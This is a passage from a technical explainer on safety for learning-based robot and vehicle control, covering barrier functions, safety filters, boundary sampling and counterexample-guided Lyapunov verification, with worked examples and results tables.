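The action with the highest V is the safest one, but it may not help with the task. A safety filter lets the controller pursue the task and changes its actions only when they would be dangerous. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) describes a filter that intervenes when its safety calculation shows that it needs to, or when new observations suggest that the calculation may be wrong. With this filter, a real quadrotor learned to fly by reinforcement learning without crashing.

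A filter that waits until the last moment can make a machine jerk. Control barrier functions allow a more gradual correction. Let h be a function that is positive inside a safe region and zero on its edge. It is a control barrier function if, everywhere in the region, the machine has an action that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. So h may fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. If the machine always obeys the condition, h never drops below h(0)e^(−αt), which is always positive if h starts positive. At each moment, the filter looks for the action u closest to the controller's choice u_c:

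minimise ‖u − u_c‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

For a slow robot that can change speed almost instantly, h can be the distance to a wall. If α is 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is four metres away, so the filter reduces a commanded speed of 3 metres per second to 2. At one metre, the limit is 0.5 metres per second.

Distance isn't a valid barrier function for a car, because brakes have limits. With α at 1 per second, a car 20 metres from a wall could approach at 20 metres per second, but to keep satisfying the condition it would have to brake at 20 metres per second squared, more than twice what most cars can manage. The spare distance, d − v²/(2a), is a valid barrier function because full braking keeps it constant.

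At 15 metres per second, the car in the earlier braking example has about 6 metres to spare. The filter makes it brake at a minimum of 6.4 metres per second squared when α is 0.5, and 1.7 when α is 2. With a larger α, the filter therefore interferes less but leaves more of the braking until later.

Training a barrier network on distance alone is a mistake because distance doesn't show whether the vehicle can still brake in time. Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, sampled 12,000 states of a simulated racing car near an obstacle. They simulated 22 emergency manoeuvres from each state and labelled the state safe only if at least one kept the car clear for 1.5 seconds. Among the states outside the obstacle, 0.34% of those below 1 metre per second were labelled unsafe, compared with 4.37% of those above 4 metres per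 second. The labels depend on which manoeuvres are simulated. With only one manoeuvre, 6.5% of all the states outside the obstacle were labelled unsafe, compared with 2.6% with all 22.

### Training the controller and the limits together

A separate filter can waste much of what the controller learned, because the controller may keep choosing actions that the filter has to replace. Another common approach is to train the controller to keep its average total penalty below a limit, but a controller can meet that limit and still have some dangerous runs.

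*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) combines reward and safety in one value. Roughly, an action's value is the smaller of the task reward it leads to and K times its safety value, where K is a large constant. If K is 1,000, an action with an expected reward of 50 and a safety value of 0.4 has a value of 50, because the cap is 400. An action with an expected reward of 80 and a safety value of −0.1 has a value of −100. The controller therefore learns to seek reward only where it can stay safe.

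They tested the method on simulated robots while a trained adversary disturbed them. The table gives the average reward, with the average safety cost per run in brackets:

| Task | Joint value | Separate filter | Limit on average penalty (PPO-Lagrangian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0.00) | 1,074 (0.97) |
| Two-legged walker | 2,870 (0.00) | 973 (0.00) | 3,963 (0.25) |
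| Balancing a pole | 999 (0.00) | 1,000 (0.00) | 506 (0.60) |

The filter was as safe as the joint method on these three tasks, but earned about a third as much reward on two of them. On the walker, the method that limits the average penalty earned the most reward but had more violations. Rao and colleagues prove that their method is safe if the network's values are exact and K is large enough. But neural networks only approximate these values, and a very large K can make training unstable, so developers have to tune K.

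### Training data near the boundary

A filter is most likely to make a dangerous mistake near the edge of the safe region, so states there should be especially useful for training. A recorded near miss provides some of these states, but developers can also calculate them if they have equations for the machine's motion.

In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) did this for a racing car. Pontryagin's principle is a set of conditions that every optimal path must satisfy. The researchers first found points where the car touched the edge of the track while moving exactly along it, and could only just avoid leaving the track. They then ran the equations of motion backwards to find the states that led to those points. Shifting these states sideways by up to 10 centimetres gave examples on both sides of the boundary.

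Both groups of networks in their comparison drew 60% of their training states from the boundary and 40% from the interior. One group used boundary states from Pontryagin's principle and the other used uniformly sampled ones. The failure rates were:

| Network and training | Uniform boundary samples | Pontryagin samples |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, 30,000 rounds | 66% | 30% |
| Three hidden layers, 30,000 rounds | 50% | 45% |
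| Three hidden layers, 70,000 rounds, predicting 4.5 seconds ahead | 35% | 16% |
| Three hidden layers, 70,000 rounds, predicting 6 seconds ahead | 47% | 36% |

The advantage shrank with longer training, which brought the failure rate down to 8%, so the samples mainly saved training time and data. The experiment shows that choosing boundary samples according to how the car moves works better than spreading them evenly. It doesn't measure the benefit of having boundary samples, because both groups had the same number. The true safe region was too complex to calculate, so the researchers measured how accurately the networks had learned it by comparing them with a larger, longer-trained network of the same kind.

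They also tested a filter on a real car with a human driver. The filter slowed the car from 13.5 to 9.7 metres per second before the turns and kept it on the track, but they didn't compare sampling methods in this test.

In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) use boundary states to train the controller itself. Working backwards from the destination, they calculate, for each time step, a set of states from which the car can safely reach the next set. They then train the controller on 100 states from each set, 60 of them near the set's edge, where the car is furthest off course and hardest to bring back.

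In simulation, all 1,000 test runs from each of three starting points reached the destination safely. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate for each starting point. Xu and colleagues didn't train a version without the extra boundary states, so it's unclear how much those states helped.

### Learning the boundary from demonstrations

Sometimes nobody can write down the failure set. Most drivers recognise tailgating, for example, but would struggle to define it. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) infers the boundary from what experts avoid. The method starts with a simple controller that pursues the goal and ignores safety. It then learns to treat states as unsafe if this controller would enter them but the experts avoid them.

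They compared this with ROCBF, an older method that treats the edge of the region covered by the demonstrations as unsafe, and with a barrier network trained on the true labels. Each cell gives the collision rate, then the success rate:

| Task | ROCBF | Yang and Sibai's method | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, round obstacle | 0% / 10% | 0% / 81% | 0% / 86% |
| Balancing a pendulum | 5% / 95% | 0.2% / 99.8% | 0.6% / 99.4% |
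| Car, square obstacle | 69% / 6% | 2% / 98% | 0.3% / 99.6% |
| Quadrotor near the ground | 75% / 0% | 17% / 77% | 1.5% / 98% |

With the round obstacle, ROCBF avoided every collision but reached the goal only a tenth of the time, because it treated as unsafe part of the region that the experts used. The new method did nearly as well as training with the true labels on the first three tasks, but had eleven times as many collisions on the quadrotor task. A shortcut that speeds up training caused part of this increase, and without it the collision rate fell to 9%.

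Demonstrations reveal only the boundary that experts respect. If every expert keeps at least two metres from cyclists, the method may learn that anything closer is a failure. Demonstrations of closer but safe passes would correct this.

### Wrong boundaries and over-caution

A filter with a wrong boundary can be worse than no filter. Vamsi and colleagues ran a route planner through 200 simulated obstacle courses, alone and with each of two filters. The learned filter used their barrier network, and the other used a simplified model of the car that ignores tyre grip.

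| Speed and method | Finished | Crashed or left the track | Stalled or ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m/s, planner alone | 172 | 1 | 27 |
| 3.5 m/s, learned filter | 166 | 0 | 34 |
| 3.5 m/s, simplified filter | 122 | 58 | 20 |
| 4.0 m/s, planner alone | 168 | 12 | 20 |
| 4.0 m/s, learned filter | 169 | 0 | 31 |
| 4.0 m/s, simplified filter | 55 | 70 | 75 |

The simplified filter caused many more crashes than it prevented. The learned filter prevented all 12 unsafe runs at the higher speed, but 11 more runs stalled, so it mostly replaced crashes with stalls. At the lower speed, it prevented one unsafe run, but six fewer runs succeeded. At 6 metres per second, the front tyres reached the limit of their grip and the learned filter steered the car into the wall.

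Developers can allow for errors in the network by raising the score a state needs to count as safe. With a threshold of zero, Vamsi and colleagues' obstacle network classified 1.7% of unsafe test states as safe. Raising the threshold to 0.2 removed all of these errors, but a higher threshold also rejects more safe states and may leave the car with no permitted way forward.

These checks cover only sampled states. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, warns that learning safety values takes many samples and that networks can forget what they learned earlier, which makes it hard to guarantee safety during training. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues treat the learned policy as an "untrusted oracle" and place it under a supervising controller. Developers can also use a verification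 program to search for states where a barrier function fails, then train on those states.

### Tasks that require contact

A clearance penalty can outweigh the reward for completing a manipulation task. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for moving a cup, and its gripper must touch the cup for 50 time steps to do so. A penalty of λ(1 − d) per step adds up to at least 50λ, so if λ is above 0.2, the robot gets a higher total reward by never picking up the cup. Developers can exempt the cup and keep the penalty for everything else, but then the reward would not encourage the robot to handle the cup gently.

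A margin based on force fits the task better. If the cup slips when the grip force F is below 4 newtons and breaks when it is above 10, the margin while the robot holds the cup is the smaller of F − 4 and 10 − F. The margin is largest, at 3 newtons, when the force is 7. The lower limit should apply only once the robot starts to lift the cup, since otherwise an empty gripper would count as a failure.

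Before contact the force is zero, so the margin against breaking the cup is the full 10 newtons even if the gripper is approaching too fast. A penalty based on the present margin would give no warning. The reachability value would already be negative if the gripper could no longer slow down enough to avoid breaking the cup, but learning this value requires data or a model that accurately represents the impact.

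## Training on counterexamples

A controller can meet a requirement at every training state and still violate it somewhere in between. Counterexample-guided training searches for these violations and adds them to the training data. In its usual form, it trains two networks together: the controller, and a function meant to prove that the controller works. The loop has four steps:

1. Train both networks on a set of states.
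2. Search for states where the requirement fails.
3. Add these counterexamples to the training set and train again.
4. Stop when the search finds none, or when a program proves that none exist.

A falsifier is a program that searches for violations. If it finds none, that does not prove there are none, because the search may have missed them. A complete verifier can also prove that no violation exists, but only for a stated model of the machine and a stated region of states. The attackers in adversarial traffic scenarios are also falsifiers, although they search over whole drives instead of single states.

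### Lyapunov functions

A barrier function shows that a machine avoids unsafe states, while a Lyapunov function shows that it reaches its target, as when a drone returns to a level hover after a gust. The Lyapunov function gives every state a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after each step under the controller. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) compare the function to energy that drains away until the system comes to rest.

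Suppose a machine is x metres from its target. Left alone, it drifts 10% further away at each step. The controller pushes it back by half of x, but never by more than 0.3 metres:

x′ = 1.1x + u, where u = −0.5x, capped at ±0.3.

Take x² as the candidate Lyapunov function. Up to 0.6 metres the cap has no effect, and the next distance is 0.6x. Beyond that, the next distance is 1.1x − 0.3:

| Distance now | Next distance | x² now | x² next |
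|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.8 m | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 2.9 m | 2.89 m | 8.41 | 8.35 |
| 3 m | 3 m | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 3.1 m | 3.11 m | 9.61 | 9.67 |

The function stops decreasing at 3 metres. States beyond that are counterexamples, and states just inside are near-counterexamples, which barely meet the requirement. The machine takes 34 steps to get back within 0.6 metres of the target when it starts from 2.9 metres, but it never comes back when it starts from 3.1 metres.

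Retraining can help only if the 0.3 cap comes from the controller rather than the actuator. If the actuator can deliver at most 0.3, then beyond 3 metres even a full push leaves the machine further away than before. No controller can bring it back, so the developers have to shrink the certified region to distances below 3 metres. If the actuator can deliver 0.6 but the controller has not learned to use it, training on states beyond 3 metres can extend the region to just under 6 metres.

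A counterexample can also come from an unsuitable Lyapunov function. A pendulum swinging to rest passes its lowest point and rises again on the other side, so the square of its angle repeatedly rises and falls, while its total energy only falls. A search would find counterexamples if the Lyapunov function were the squared angle but none if it were the total energy, even though the pendulum moves the same way in both cases. This is why the loop usually retrains both the controller and the Lyapunov network.

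### How the search works

A common falsifier starts from random states and moves each one, step by step, in the direction that makes the violation worse (projected gradient descent). *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two alternatives. One trains a generator network to turn random numbers directly into counterexamples. The other moves a swarm of candidate states, steering each towards the worst violations that it and the swarm have found so far. The swarm method doesn't need gradients, which can vanish when a network's output is close to its limit.

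Hu and colleagues don't compare the three methods. Two of their examples use gradient search alone, one combines it with a swarm, and none uses the generator. The state in each example has only two or three numbers, so the results give little reason to prefer any of the methods on a larger machine.

A verifier has to cover every state in the region, so it calculates bounds over whole intervals. In the example, if x is between 1 and 2 metres, the next x² is at most 3.61 and the current x² is at least 1. These bounds don't rule out an increase, so the verifier splits the interval and tries again on the pieces. With bounds this crude, a piece that starts at 1 metre can be up to 18 centimetres wide and still pass. At 2.9 metres it must be narrower than 9 millimetres, and at 2.99 metres narrower than 1 millimetre. The verifier therefore does a large share of its work on near-counterexamples.

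*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a widely used verifier speeds this up. The verifier bounds the function with sloping planes instead of fixed numbers, and processes tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". Many older solvers can't make much use of parallel hardware, and some handle only particular kinds of network or equation.

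Pieces also have to be tiny near the target, where the Lyapunov function and its decrease both approach zero. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) leaves out a small neighbourhood of the target. Under further conditions, the proof can still show that the machine ends up close to the target, but not that it settles exactly there. Hu and colleagues fill this gap with a separate analysis based on the machine's nearly linear behaviour near the target.

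A region can fail a verifier's check without containing a real violation. The solver Hu and colleagues use stops splitting regions at a minimum size and reports any it still can't verify. They therefore sample states around each reported region and add only those that violate the training requirement to the training data.

### How near misses enter the training

Most versions of the loop train on states that only just pass as well as on failures. One way to include these states is to set a stricter condition in training than the proof needs. If training requires x² to fall by at least 1% per step, the states between 2.86 and 3 metres count as violations, even though the machine returns from all of them. Mandal and colleagues trained their function to fall by at least 0.0001 per step, while the verifier checked only for a fall of 0.0000001. The larger training threshold leaves some room for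 error at states between the training samples.

The margin can be too large or too small. In the example, requiring a 10% fall would make every state beyond 1.98 metres a violation, and with an actuator limit of 0.3, no training could remove all the violations. Hu and colleagues warn that a large margin forces the controller to act harshly and can make training diverge. A very small margin allows sluggish behaviour and may be smaller than the solver's rounding error.

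Sampling around each counterexample also adds near misses to the training data. Suppose the actuator can deliver 0.6, and the search finds a violation at 3.5 metres. The network might learn to push harder at exactly 3.5 metres but leave its output at 3.4 unchanged. The next search would then find a violation at 3.4, and so on. Mandal and colleagues avoid this overfitting by adding several states close to each counterexample. If the violation is near the boundary, for instance at 3.05 metres, some samples within 20 centimetres of it narrowly pass.

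One test of training on counterexamples used a simulated spacecraft that had to dock with another under a speed limit that tightened as it approached. Ordinary reinforcement learning hadn't been enough. One early network docked in all 4,000 test runs but obeyed the speed limit in only 5% of them.

With the loop and the verifier Marabou, they proved that a controller docks safely from starting positions up to 3 metres away in each direction. From 4 metres, none of the five attempts finished within the 12-hour limit. Chaining five controllers, each delivering the spacecraft to a region that an earlier one covers, extended the proof to 11 metres in under six hours. The main experiments compare types of certificate, so they don't show how much the extra samples around each counterexample contributed.

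### Early states of failed runs

A counterexample can also be a whole failed run, and developers then have to decide which part of it to learn from. In *Learning Distributed Controllers for V-Formation*, Roy, Smolka and colleagues (2020) trained a network to bring seven simulated aircraft into a V formation. Each aircraft receives only the positions and velocities of its neighbours. The network learned by imitating a slower program that uses data from all seven aircraft.

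After training, they ran the network from 10,000 random starts. From each failed run they took the first k states, let the slower program fly from each one, and added its flights to the training data. They left out the late states because these often result from accumulated mistakes, as when the flock has already split in two, and a better controller would never reach them. But k must not be too small, because the decisive error may come ten steps into the run.

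| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original data | 90.08% |
| Retrained, k = 10 | 93.04% |
| Retrained, k = 30 | 94.95% |
| Retrained, k = 35 | 95.16% |
| As much data as for k = 35, but no counterexamples | 90.51% |

The last row is the most informative because roughly tripling the ordinary data gained less than half a percentage point, while the same amount of data chosen from failed runs halved the number of failures. The gap between k = 30 and k = 35 is small enough to be due to chance, and larger values of k also supplied more data.

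For all three values of k, the success rate stopped improving after four rounds of retraining. Even with k = 35, about one run in twenty failed. Roy and colleagues had no verifier for this task. They estimated the remaining failure rate from random runs, which can't rule out a rare group of failures.

### When the counterexamples don't run out

The loop never ends if the required region includes states from which the machine can't recover. With an actuator limit of 0.3, a developer who requires x² to fall everywhere up to 4 metres will keep finding violations between 3 and 4 metres. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) had this problem with a simulated quadrotor in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*. When they required the Lyapunov function to fall throughout a large box of states, the falsifier always found new counterexamples.

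They changed the requirement to cover only states in the box that are also inside the certified region. From each of these, the next state must have a lower function value and remain in the box. In the one-dimensional example, this means checking only states where x² is below 9, so the violation at 3.5 metres no longer counts.

A network could satisfy this requirement by certifying almost no states, so Yang and colleagues choose some states that the certified region ought to include and penalise the networks for leaving them out. With this formulation, the falsifier soon stopped finding violations during training on the quadrotor. The team ran the slow verifier only after that, instead of in every round as earlier methods did.

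A poor starting point can also keep the loop from finishing. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that counterexamples then accumulate faster than training can remove them. They build a roughly working controller in the first stage and use counterexamples only in the second.

The first stage uses a theorem by Zubov about a function that lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 at the edge of the region from which the machine can return. The network estimates this function, and training uses some states from inside the estimated region and others where the estimate is close to 1. Random sampling would rarely find states inside the region. For a cart balancing a pole, the final region filled less than 1% of the training box.

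They then checked the cart's controller in three ways, and report how often each kind of training passed:

| Training | Formal proof | Gradient search finds no violation | Sampled runs all return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample loop alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First stage alone | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Both stages, but random samples in the first | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both stages | 100% | 100% | 100% |

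In the second row, every sampled run returned to the target, but the gradient search found states where the Lyapunov function rises. The sampled runs don't show whether the controller had a rare fault or the fault was only in the function.

Other teams use simpler methods to find good starting values. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also report that random starting values often fail, so they first train the controller to imitate a standard linear one. Hu and colleagues first train the Lyapunov network to produce a bowl-shaped function around the target. But a linear controller is designed to work near the target, and Li and colleagues argue that depending on such starting values keeps the certified regions small.

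### Forgetting and stopping too early

Fixing one violation can cause another, as in the seesaw problem with driving controllers. If the network in the example learns to push with 0.6 at 3.5 metres and also starts doing so at 0.2 metres, the machine overshoots the target by 0.38 metres.

Keeping old counterexamples in the training set helps. Ledesma Martin and Pauli run a falsifier during each training round and a verifier at the end of the round. They draw fresh random states for every round, but keep all the verifier's counterexamples until training ends. Mandal and colleagues retrain with a learning rate 50 times lower than in the first round, so that new counterexamples change the networks only slightly. In the second stage of their method, Li and colleagues penalise changes to the Lyapunov function at the target and at the edge of the training region.

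Developers also have to decide when to stop training on counterexamples. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) ends this stage when fewer than 1% of cases are violations and the store of counterexamples has not grown for 100 rounds. This is a reasonable signal for moving on to further refinement, but it isn't a proof, because the remaining violations could all lie in one region that the machine often visits.

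### Larger machines and wrong models

The computation needed for a proof grows quickly with the number of dimensions in the state. Splitting each dimension into ten gives 10,000 pieces for four dimensions and a trillion for twelve. Yang and colleagues needed 33 seconds to verify a controller for a pendulum, which has two dimensions, and 1.1 hours for a quadrotor with six. A version of the quadrotor that senses its height with a simple lidar has eight dimensions and took 8.9 hours. The researchers describe eight dimensions as still moderate and leave camera images to future work. Verifying a controller that works from images would also require a model of what the camera records in every state.

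The calculation is even harder when motion is continuous instead of divided into steps. Li and colleagues needed 21 hours for the cart. In 58 hours, they proved only that their six-dimensional quadrotor never leaves a certain small set of states.

In twelve dimensions, training could no longer remove all the counterexamples. Even after prolonged training, a longer search often found more. But more than a million simulated runs from the estimated region all returned to the target. By the rule of three, this puts the failure rate below about 3 in a million for starts drawn in the same way. This is useful evidence about the controller, but it doesn't prove that every start will succeed, and both results depend on the simulator.

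Even a complete proof applies only to the equations that the developers gave the verifier. If the machine in the example drifts by 15% per step instead of the modelled 10%, the boundary moves from 3 metres to 2. A controller certified up to 2.9 metres would lose control of the machine at 2.5 metres, because the next step would take it farther out, to 2.575 metres. Retraining on counterexamples from the wrong model wouldn't reveal this error.

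Developers can ask for a proof that covers a range of models. If they know only that the drift is between 5% and 15%, they can certify distances below 2 metres. Similarly, Hu and colleagues work out which models fit a set of noisy measurements and require the Lyapunov function to decrease under every one. This worked for a simulated pendulum with both 50 and 1,000 measurements, but more data made the proof harder because the limit they assume for the total noise grows with the number of measurements.

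The method also needs a list of the terms that might appear in the equations of motion, such as the sine of the pendulum's angle. Unnecessary terms do no harm, but if the list omits a real force, the proof may not hold for the machine.
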